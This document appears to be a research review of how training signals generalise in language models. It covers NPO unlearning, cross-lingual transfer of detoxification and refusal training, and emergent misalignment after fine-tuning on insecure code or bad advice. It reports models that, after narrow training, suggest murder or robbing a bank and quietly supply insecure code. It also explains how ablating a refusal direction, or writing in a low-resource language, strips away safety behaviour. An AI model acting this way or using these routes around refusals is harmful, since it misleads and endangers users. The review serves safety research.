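Researchers still disagree about whether penalties make a model's answers less diverse. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same formula as Zhu and colleagues, in which a penalty raises each alternative's score in proportion to its probability, but concludes that penalties drive a model towards a few answers. *SPS* (2026) also argues that squeezing reduces diversity in reinforcement learning. The small-step rule above allows both outcomes, depending on how likely the penalised token was. If a wrong solution has a thousand tokens, one penalty applies to all of them, including some that were unlikely when the model wrote them.

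*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives that penalising a wrong answer does most harm to correct answers when the wrong answer is unlikely or its representation resembles that of a correct one. Yet models learn more from near misses than from random errors, according to work cited in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026). Penalising a near miss may be useful when the model is likely to produce it and can represent the mistake separately from the correct steps around it.

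### Negative preference optimisation

Unlearning often has to penalise a fixed set of answers, so the penalties do not stop by themselves. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, gave the loss a floor by dropping the preferred answer from DPO. If r is the penalised answer's current probability divided by its probability before training, the loss (NPO) is

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

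The NPO loss falls towards zero, its lower limit, as r, the answer's probability divided by its starting probability, approaches zero. Its gradient is the one used in gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 1, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely and 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point at a steady rate, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

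Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO) were both tested on a Llama 2 7B model that had been fine-tuned on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The aim was to make the model behave as if it had never seen some of those authors. With two authors to forget, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. With 20 authors to forget and ten epochs of unlearning, only NPO combined with continued training on the other authors produced a model that kept most of its general ability and was statistically close to one that had never seen the 20.

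NPO limits how far a penalty goes but does not determine what replaces the answer. Its weight is 1 at the first step however unlikely the answer is, so the first step in the four-answer example would be the same as before. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the same set of invented authors. NPO lowered the probability of a sentence stating that one author writes in English from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then restated the fact as "She mainly writes in English." Gradient ascent left another model repeating the word "always". The paper proposes penalising the model's own most likely answers along with the original one, so that the probability cannot simply move to a paraphrase.

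### How large a share penalties should have

Too much weight on penalties can also spread probability too widely, the reverse of squeezing. In work from 2026, Decugis and colleagues trained models on 25,000 programming problems and varied the weight of penalties relative to rewards. Extra weight on rewards made the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model collapse, while extra weight on penalties raised it. Too much weight on penalties made the updates nearly identical for every problem, so they no longer carried information about what separated right answers from wrong ones.

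Decugis and colleagues trace the rise in entropy to the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent, a penalty barely lifts tokens that the model almost never writes, because the lift is proportional to their probability. Adam's rescaling moves all these tokens by about the same amount, and the movement is upwards if penalties outweigh rewards. This adds noise because most of the many thousands of tokens in the vocabulary are wrong at any given point. They recommend starting with equal weights and strengthening the penalties only if entropy collapses. Their 7-billion-parameter runs used penalties two to three times as strong as rewards, and their 32-billion-parameter run used 1.25 times.

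Training dominated by penalties can also be unpredictable. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports two such runs with identical settings. One stayed fairly stable, while the other collapsed after about 78 steps.

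## Training in English and testing in other languages

Developers collect most of their safety data in English, so it matters whether a training signal in English changes a model's answers in other languages. A multilingual model uses the same weights for all its languages, and by the first-order rule, English training affects another language to the extent that the two languages' gradients overlap. Researchers have measured this transfer for toxic text, refusals and unlearning. Each study trained on between 40 and 34,668 examples of one kind, rather than on a single example.

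### Less toxic text in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, were the first to show that preference training against toxic text carries over to languages absent from the training data. They used DPO to train models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a preferred non-toxic continuation and a rejected toxic one. Training ended when the loss on held-out data stopped falling, and the larger models saw each pair up to 20 times.

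They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages designed to provoke toxic text, sampled 25 short continuations of each, and scored them with an automatic toxicity detector. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 |
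| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The larger models improved less, but size may not be the reason, because Li, Yong and Bach trained all the weights of the two small models and used a form of LoRA that adjusted under 2% of the parameters for the others. Every model's text became somewhat less fluent. BLOOM 7.1B's scores on general tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese changed by less than a point. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

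### Neurons that work in many languages

Li, Yong and Bach looked for the cause in mGPT's MLP layers, which contain 196,608 neurons. Each neuron has a key vector k, which detects a pattern in the incoming representation x, and a value vector v, which the neuron adds to the output when it is active:

MLP(x) = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, with aⱼ = φ(kⱼ·x)

The function φ is close to zero when kⱼ·x is strongly negative and grows when it is positive.

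The researchers first trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic English comments. It was right 94% of the time, but labelling every comment harmless would have been right about 90% of the time. The classifier's weights gave them a direction for toxicity, and they picked the 100 value vectors closest to it. Of these, 36 belonged to neurons that were active on average while the model continued toxic English prompts.

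The search used only English, but the neurons it found work in many languages. Comparing a neuron's value vector with the model's word vectors shows which words it promotes. One of the 36 value vectors promoted sexual words in several languages, including English, Spanish and Italian. Toxic prompts in many languages activated the same keys. When the researchers raised the activation of four sexual neurons, harmless openings such as "I want to" led to obscene text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. Lowering the activation of all 36 neurons cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. After the English DPO training, these neurons were less active in every language.

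The gradient kernel shows why both halves of the neuron matter. Let g(x) list how strongly each number in the layer's output raises the score of a toxic continuation. For an English representation x and a Hindi one x′, a key vector adds this much to the kernel:

φ′(k·x) φ′(k·x′) × (v·g(x)) (v·g(x′)) × (x·x′)

The first pair of factors is large only if both prompts activate the neuron, and the second pair is positive if the neuron promotes toxic words in both languages. The last factor measures how similar the two representations are. If either pair or the last factor is near zero, an English penalty hardly changes what that key does in Hindi.

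The interventions show that these neurons can control toxicity, but not that DPO worked mainly through them. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models. Languages partly share toxicity features, but the amount of sharing varies between language pairs, and it is clearest in the middle layers.

### A generalisation gradient over languages

If transfer depends on similar representations, it should be stronger for languages that the model represents much as it does English. Li, Yong and Bach used 200 toxic prompts and their translations to measure how often a sentence could be matched to its English counterpart by its representation. Matching accuracy correlated with the percentage fall in toxicity (r = 0.73).

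This is a generalisation gradient with languages in place of colours. As in Shepard's theory, distance is measured inside the learner, and it accounts for about 54% of the variation between languages. The decline with distance may not be smooth, because seven Romance and Germanic languages cluster at the top and Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech at the bottom, and two clusters alone can produce a strong correlation. The bottom four also had the least pretraining data in mGPT, so the effect of distance from English is hard to separate from the effect of scarce data.

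### Changing the training language

Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, varied the training language. They fine-tuned models on 300 neutral sentences in one of seven languages and measured toxicity in the others. In Aya Expanse 8B, whose average toxicity score was 23.1 out of 100, Spanish training lowered the average by 10.4 points and German by 9.3. English training raised it by 2.0 points, Chinese by 8.2 and Hindi by 9.6. (The paper's text credits English with a fall of 2.34, but its table gives that figure to Arabic.)

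English training also raised toxicity in English, by 1.4 points, and Hindi training raised it in Hindi by 12.7. Since the training failed even in its own language, this result is little evidence of a failure to transfer from English. Where the training worked, the effect spread to other languages. Training on Spanish sentences lowered toxicity by 16.2 points in Spanish, 16.8 in German and 5.7 in Hindi. Imitating neutral sentences may be a weaker signal than DPO, which also shows the model what to avoid.

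Beniwal and colleagues measured how much knowledge the model lost using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They report that training on one language preserved text prediction better than training on a mixture of languages. But perplexity mostly reflects fluency, so it is weak evidence about knowledge.

### Refusals in twelve languages

Earlier researchers found that refusals of harmful requests transfer poorly from English to other languages, and released models still have this problem. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of them in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

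A controlled experiment gives a more favourable result. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started with two Llama models that others had modified to stop them refusing. They used DPO to train the models to refuse rather than give harmful answers, then tested them on 1,400 requests in each of 12 European languages. The table gives average harmful-response rates (%) for two groups of languages. The first group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the second is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

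| Training data | 8B, first group | 8B, second group | 70B, first group | 70B, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| 2,889 English pairs | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| 34,668 pairs in all 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training on English pairs alone removed most harmful answers in every language, and the 8B model did better on average with them than with the full set. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training is not enough, which is fair for the 70B model because it still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian.

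Two features of the experiment probably inflate the transfer. The models had learned to refuse before that behaviour was removed, so the training may have revived an old skill, as the one-example repairs did. The 8B model also switched languages more often after English-only training, and the share of its replies in the language of the request fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe whatever language the user wrote in.

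Transfer was also lopsided. After training on English pairs, the 8B model answered 0.9% of harmful requests in English and 6.2% in Latvian. After training on Latvian pairs, it answered 8.1% in Latvian and 35.0% in English. The gradient kernel is symmetric, so the asymmetry must come from something else, such as different loss slopes or changes during training.

### How universal is the refusal direction?

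Studies of the models' representations have changed the explanation for weak refusals outside English. Wang and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each language by subtracting the average representation of harmless requests from that of harmful ones. They removed the component along one of these directions from a model's representations while it answered. Removing the English direction made several models answer many more harmful requests in all 14 languages. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had about the same effect, and the directions were nearly parallel to one another.

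Models therefore seem to use the same mechanism to refuse requests across these languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful requests outside English activate it too weakly, because the model separates them less clearly from harmless ones. Their separation scores only partly support this. Llama separated the two kinds of request more clearly in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), although it refused far more reliably in German.

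Results from 2026 limit the claim of universality. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the method on Qwen2.5 14B with three languages that have less training data:

| Language | Harmful-response rate (%) | After adding the English direction (%) | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | not reported | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 0.169 |
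| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 0.046 |

Belarusian behaved much like English, and the Belarusian direction also transferred well. Removing the Bashkir direction, however, barely affected refusals in English. This may be partly because the model seldom refuses in Bashkir, so the difference between harmful and harmless requests in that language contains little information about refusal. The Bashkir and English directions were almost at right angles in the layer Ivanova used, but more similar in later layers.

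Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English direction, r, is present in another language's direction, s, as (r·s)/(r·r). Across three models and four African languages, 11 of 12 values were below 10%, with Swahili in Llama the exception at 27%. Half were negative for literal translations. Their main figures come from one layer, but Ivanova's results suggest that the signal can peak at other layers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) also finds that sharing across languages depends on the model's architecture and on depth.

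Languages also share some of the neurons involved in refusals. In *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), suppressing a small set of these shared neurons weakened safety in many languages at once, and *Safety Kernel* (2026) reports a similar result. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that such neurons also overlap between text and images, but less than between languages.

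### Facts that survive in another language

Unlearning a fact transfers less reliably. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught Aya Expanse 8B facts about 200 invented authors in ten languages, then used five epochs of unlearning in one language to remove what it had learned about two of them (40 questions). The effect stayed mostly in that language. Transfer was somewhat stronger between languages with similar syntax, but the correlation was only 0.35 to 0.40.

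Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5 7B facts in a single language, then had it unlearn those about two authors by training it to prefer "I don't know". When they taught and unlearned the facts in English, the model's score on English questions fell by 90 points, from 93. Unlearning in German lowered the English score by only 17 points, and unlearning in Chinese by 7. But when the facts had been taught in Turkish, unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score by 55 points, although the model could answer few of the questions in English.

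According to Xiang and colleagues, this happens because the early and middle layers represent a question similarly in different languages, while later layers produce the answer in a particular language. Unlearning mainly changed the later layers. Shifting the representations back recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, which suggests that the training had suppressed the facts without erasing them.

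Unlearning in one script can fail to carry over to the same language in another script. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) used Hindi questions in Latin letters to make a model unlearn answers. In one example, the correct answer's probability fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for the Latin-script question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in Hindi script. Across 174 combinations of language and script, they stopped each run once it had removed about 95% of what the model had learned in the training language. By then, at least 90% had been removed in 18%, 30% or 71% of the other languages, depending on the method. The method that reached 71% also pushed answers below the level of a model that had never learned the facts, so some of its reach was excess damage.

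The results for stereotypes differed from those for facts. After Farashah and colleagues trained the same model for one epoch in English to answer "Unknown" to questions about national stereotypes, it gave fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages. When training included no penalty for departing from the original model, the model also gave neutral answers to unrelated questions. Some of the wide transfer may therefore come from a general tendency to answer "Unknown".

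### Why toxicity and refusals might differ

Part of the contrast arises because refusal researchers tend to focus on the harmful answers that remain, while toxicity researchers tend to focus on the reduction. English training cut Aya-23's toxicity measure by 59% and mGPT's by 92%, and it cut the 8B Llama's harmful-response rate by 96%. These figures do not show that refusals transfer less well, though the tests are not equivalent, since a single toxic continuation out of 25 counts as a failure in the toxicity test.

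The studies of detoxification and refusal also tested different languages. The toxicity detector supports only languages with fairly large amounts of data, whereas the worst refusal failures occur in languages such as Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. Detoxification might also fail in those languages.

Detoxification may still transfer across languages better than refusal does, because toxicity lies largely in the words a model produces. If training suppresses the neurons that promote toxic words, almost any other continuation is an improvement. Refusal requires a model to recognise a harmful request, often from a sentence with no offensive words, and still answer similar harmless ones. Models understand languages with little training data less well, so the shared mechanism for refusing may never receive a strong enough signal. By the same reasoning, detoxification training in English should work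 less well on insults that depend on local knowledge, which Li, Yong and Bach did not analyse separately.

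## Training on bad advice or insecure code and testing on unrelated questions

Narrow training can produce behaviour of a kind that the training data did not contain. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure computer code may suggest murder to a user who is tired of her husband. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers. Most of the experiments used about 4,000 to 6,000 different examples of one kind. Those with a known schedule usually trained the models on each example one to three times.

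### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and answers. Each answer was only code with a security flaw, without any comment or warning. They usually trained the model on the data once. Afterwards, it wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests.

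They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm and for coherence, and incoherent answers did not count. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

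The choice of questions inflates these figures. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original team picked the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had preregistered, the rate was 6%.

Control experiments narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have a similar effect, so programming data alone is not responsible. A model trained to comply with harmful requests answered them but did not become broadly misaligned, while the models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing such requests. The rate at which a model answers harmful requests therefore measures something different from emergent misalignment.

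For the last control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user explicitly asked for code with flaws, for example to teach a class. This did not produce similar misalignment either. They conclude that what matters is the intent the answers seem to express, since giving a teacher flawed code on request is helpful and slipping it to an unsuspecting user is not. There is also a simpler possibility. An obedient model already finds insecure code fairly probable when the user asks for it, so the loss slope is smaller and training changes the weights less. The control doesn't separate these explanations, but it does show that the same answers can generalise differently after different requests. (Developers can use this to limit the spread, by adding suitable instructions to the training data.)

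The effect does not depend on a model's earlier safety training, since Betley and colleagues also found it in a Qwen model that had only been pretrained. They had to put the test questions inside a programming task because this model answered everything with code.

### Wrong advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues obtained the same result with ordinary advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers in any of the eight subjects caused misalignment, but correct answers did not. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the model trained on incorrect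 car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

Only some of the training answers had to be bad. For health advice, it was enough for 25% of the 6,000 answers to be subtly wrong, while for code, 75% had to be insecure.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model wrote its own answers and a grader rewarded incorrect ones, which also caused misalignment. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written answer, so the model is unlikely to have picked up a general hostility from hidden traces in someone else's text. Wang and colleagues infer that the model already had an internal representation of broad misbehaviour, which training could easily strengthen.

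### Why a general trait might be easier to learn

Fine-tuned models often generalise much more widely than the size principle predicts. By this principle, a learner who assumes that the examples come at random from everything the rule covers should conclude from six thousand examples of bad medical advice that the rule covers only medicine. If a tenth of all questions were medical, each example would favour that conclusion by a factor of 10 over a rule that covers all questions.

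Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (ICLR 2026) explain this by comparing the two solutions. Ordinary training on 6,000 pieces of bad medical advice made a model misbehave on about 40% of general questions. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. When one example in six was bad, the model still became generally misaligned, and with a smaller share of bad examples it learned neither behaviour well. The researchers produced a narrowly misaligned model only by adding a penalty to the loss for any change in its answers outside medicine. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

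The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data than the narrow one, with a smaller change to the weights. It was also more stable. When the researchers mixed random noise into the learned weights, the narrow solution's loss rose faster. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned.

Training on bad medical advice plausibly leads to bad advice on other subjects because a narrow rule has to identify medical questions before it applies. Suppose a model gives bad advice when it judges a question to be medical, and good advice otherwise. It may be only 50% sure that a training question about jaw pain is medical, since the problem might be dental. It then gives the bad answer a probability of about 0.5, for a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69, while a model that always gives bad advice would have a loss near zero. If the training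 set contains only bad medical advice, no example in it raises the loss of a model that gives bad advice on every subject.

The difference in loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because the narrow model was trained with an extra penalty and would be expected to fit the data somewhat worse. The reversion is better evidence, since it shows that ordinary training leads away from the narrow solution even when it starts there. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also failed to find a good narrow solution in an independent search. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and none gave a clearly better-behaved model at a similar training loss.

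Soligo and colleagues also trained on very small datasets, repeated many times, using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. With the smallest possible matrices (rank 1), training on about four examples could produce a narrow model, though a weak one, while five sometimes caused emergent misalignment, in which the model misbehaves broadly.

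### Personas

These results leave open why "be generally bad" should be such an easy direction for the weights to take. Wang and colleagues looked for the answer in GPT-4o's representations, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a representation h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is called a feature, and its weight a measures how active the feature is. The researchers started with 2.1 million features and selected the 1,000 whose activity on the test questions rose most after training on incorrect answers. They then tested each one by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's representations as it answered. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.

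The most powerful feature, which the researchers named the toxic persona, activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary web text. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features activate on sarcasm. The researchers propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones. On this account, fine-tuning on incorrect advice strengthens a bad character because doing so lowers the loss, and the model then also shows that character's other behaviour.

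The researchers selected the features for their power to cause misalignment, so the success of steering was partly guaranteed. Two results are more impressive: the same features worked in models trained on different subjects, and the rise in the toxic persona's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. But the toxic persona does not fully explain the misalignment. Steering towards it produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, even though the training data contained factual errors. Different datasets also activated different mixtures of the ten features.

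Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. The team searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes other features that became less active after training on bad data. Reactivating some of them restored good behaviour.

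*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general version of this account. A language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training answer can then be treated as evidence about which character is speaking. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of a helpful character over a malicious one, and the malicious character is ten times as likely to give a user flawed code without warning. Three such answers would make the odds even. This account explains the teaching control, where the user asks for the flaws. Both characters are about equally likely to supply them on request, so the odds hardly move.

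This account explains the rates of misbehaviour less well. A complete change of character should affect most answers, but GPT-4o misbehaved in only 20% of answers, even on questions that favoured misbehaviour. A mixture of characters could produce any rate, so the account is hard to refute unless something else predicts the mixture. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is.

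### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil persona. They argue that misbehaviour weakens as test prompts become less like the training data, so that emergent misalignment has a generalisation gradient like any other learned response. They measured distance in the original model, before any bad training:

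distance = 1 − cos(h, m)

Here h is the representation of the test prompt in one of the model's layers, m is the average representation of the training prompts, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The experiments covered 12 combinations of model and dataset. Each dataset had 5,000 or 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad medical, financial or sports advice, and the models were trained on it for one or three passes. The test used 822 prompts from real users that could be answered harmfully, and a language model scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil).

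The scores fell with distance in all 12 combinations, with an average Spearman rank correlation of −0.73. The original models showed almost no trend (−0.07), so the decline came from the training.

The correlation does not describe single prompts, however. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages. Averaging over 20 prompts removes most of the variation that has nothing to do with distance. If r is the correlation for single prompts and the relation is roughly linear, the correlation for averages of 20 has the square

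r² / (r² + (1 − r²)/20)

Setting this equal to 0.73² gives an r with a magnitude of about 0.23. Distance would then account for only about 5% of the variation between single prompts, so it could describe the average trend well but still be a poor predictor of how a model will answer a given question. The results shown for each model also come from the layer with the best correlation, which makes the relationship look a little stronger, although the trend appeared across many layers.

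Open-endedness may explain part of the gradient with distance for the three advice datasets, because prompts closer to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, and open-ended questions give a model more opportunity to misbehave. For insecure code, distance and open-endedness were not strongly linked, so open-endedness cannot explain the gradient there.

Li and colleagues then compared training with prompting the original models to behave badly, using either an instruction to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. If bad training merely switched on an evil persona, all three methods should give similar gradients. The table shows the correlation between distance and evil scores on 2,000 unfiltered prompts, for models trained on insecure code.

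| Model | After training | Instruction to be evil | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |

Only training gave a clear negative correlation in every model, but in Olmo the plain instruction gave the same correlation. A negative correlation therefore doesn't reliably show that a behaviour spread from training data. The comparison also assumes that a persona created by an instruction should act like one created by training, which supporters of the persona account may reject.

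Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question, or rephrasing it, could greatly change the average evil score even though the meaning stayed the same. Distance from the training data barely predicted these changes, with correlations of −0.23 to +0.07. Li and colleagues got correlations of 0.33 to 0.75 by using a direction fitted to the evil scores of other prompts. Zhang and colleagues also used the original model's representations of test prompts to predict how well two fine-tuned Qwen models would behave on them, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Their predictions did not require a prompt's distance from the training data, so they may partly reflect which questions tend to get bad answers after any bad training.

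### Does one direction serve all datasets?

If training strengthens one general trait, models trained on different bad data should change in the same direction. In earlier work, Soligo and colleagues took the difference between a model's average representations of misaligned and aligned answers, and found that this misalignment direction was nearly the same for different kinds of bad advice. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained a small Qwen model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They found that the same three attention heads, which move information between tokens, were among the five most important in all three versions. Restoring the original output of the top five heads cut misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance version, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports version and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version,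 though they tested this on only nine prompts.

All of these datasets consist of advice. Li and colleagues found that the directions did not agree when models were trained on data in different formats. In Olmo, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The directions for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

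They also tried removing a direction from the representations of the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This increase is hard to reconcile with one universal direction for misalignment. It is also surprising on any account, because the insecure-code direction is at right angles to the medical one, so removing it would be expected to do little. The insecure-code direction may contain something that reduces misaligned answers in the medical model, or removing it may simply have disrupted the model. The comparison did not include removing a random direction, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

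To isolate the effect of format, Li and colleagues rewrote the same content in another format. For example, a piece of bad medical advice became a function that returned the same verdict, and insecure code became advice about programming. Misalignment was on average 52.5% lower with the code format than with the advice format, so its spread depends on the format of the bad answers as well as their content. Betley and colleagues had already found that the format requested at test time matters too. After they trained models on insecure code, asking for answers in the form of Python code raised the rate of misalignment in every model, including some that had seemed unaffected.

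### Task and topic

Changing the format usually changes the task too, since completing a function differs from giving advice. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied task and topic separately, using a grid of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). Each of the 12 cells had 4,100 training prompts with harmful answers. They trained a separate model on each cell and tested it on all 12.

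Misalignment spread further between topics than between tasks. A model trained to give harmful medical tutoring was also likely to misbehave when it tutored someone in finance, but less so when it summarised a medical text. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the model tell the user what to do. The main results come from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and results from smaller Llama and Olmo models were mostly similar.

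Some tasks leave more room for harm than others. A summary of a mathematics passage, for example, leaves very little. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room for harm each prompt left, and prompts with higher ratings produced more misalignment. But this cannot explain why misalignment was usually highest when the training task and the test task matched.

An artificial version of the experiment removes the problem by giving every prompt equal room for misbehaviour. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on sequences of symbols. The topic determined which symbols could follow one another, and the task determined which of them formed the answer. Every task had two valid answers, such as the first or last item in the sequence, and the researchers arbitrarily called one aligned and the other misaligned. After training on misaligned answers for one topic and task,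 the model still gave many misaligned answers on other topics but far fewer on other tasks, even when the topics were similar. Tasks that the model had learned well also spread misalignment more widely than tasks that were hard for it.

This makes the test questions in the original experiments look more closely related to the training data than their topics suggest. Car maintenance has little to do with getting money quickly, but in both cases a user asks for practical advice and the model gives it. The gains from training on a single mathematics problem followed a similar pattern, carrying over between branches of mathematics but not between types of logic puzzle.

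The trait and distance explanations could both be right. As with toxicity, training should spread between two inputs when the same neurons promote the behaviour for both and the model represents the inputs similarly. A shared trait would meet the first condition, because the same internal direction makes both wrong car advice and a plan to rob a bank more likely. Prompts further from the training data would meet the second condition less well. Training on bad advice or insecure code could therefore strengthen a trait that a model already has and still affect some prompts much more than others.

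### How common is it?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less reliable in other models. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, for one pass over 5,400 examples of insecure code. They repeated each run with a second random seed and compared every model with one trained on secure code. The table shows how much lower the model trained on insecure code scored on a ten-point alignment scale, for the five models with a statistically significant difference in at least one run.

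| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |

\* Statistically significant

Only two of the 12 models were consistently misaligned. That count depends heavily on the significance test, since Llama-3.1-70B had a larger average difference (1.53) than Qwen3-235B (1.12) but did not qualify. The effect grew with model size (r = 0.67), mainly because of the models above 200 billion parameters.

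The result is also specific to insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the same test. They point out that the test's questions about harm and human safety overlap with the medical data, so some of the misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself.

One paper attributes emergent misalignment to overtraining. In the insecure-code runs that produced misalignment, models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment became detectable, so stopping early usually avoided it. For GPT-4o, which does not allow stopping early, lowering the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept almost all of the coding skill. These results fit poorly with the idea that a general trait is the easiest way to learn the task, because the models seem to have learned the narrow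 task first. The results for bad medical advice fit that idea better, since misalignment appeared after about 39% of the learning and stopping early could not prevent it without losing much of what the models would have learned of the task.

Misalignment may seem to start late partly because the test misses earlier changes. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers. A model that looks safe when training stops early could have undergone the same internal change.

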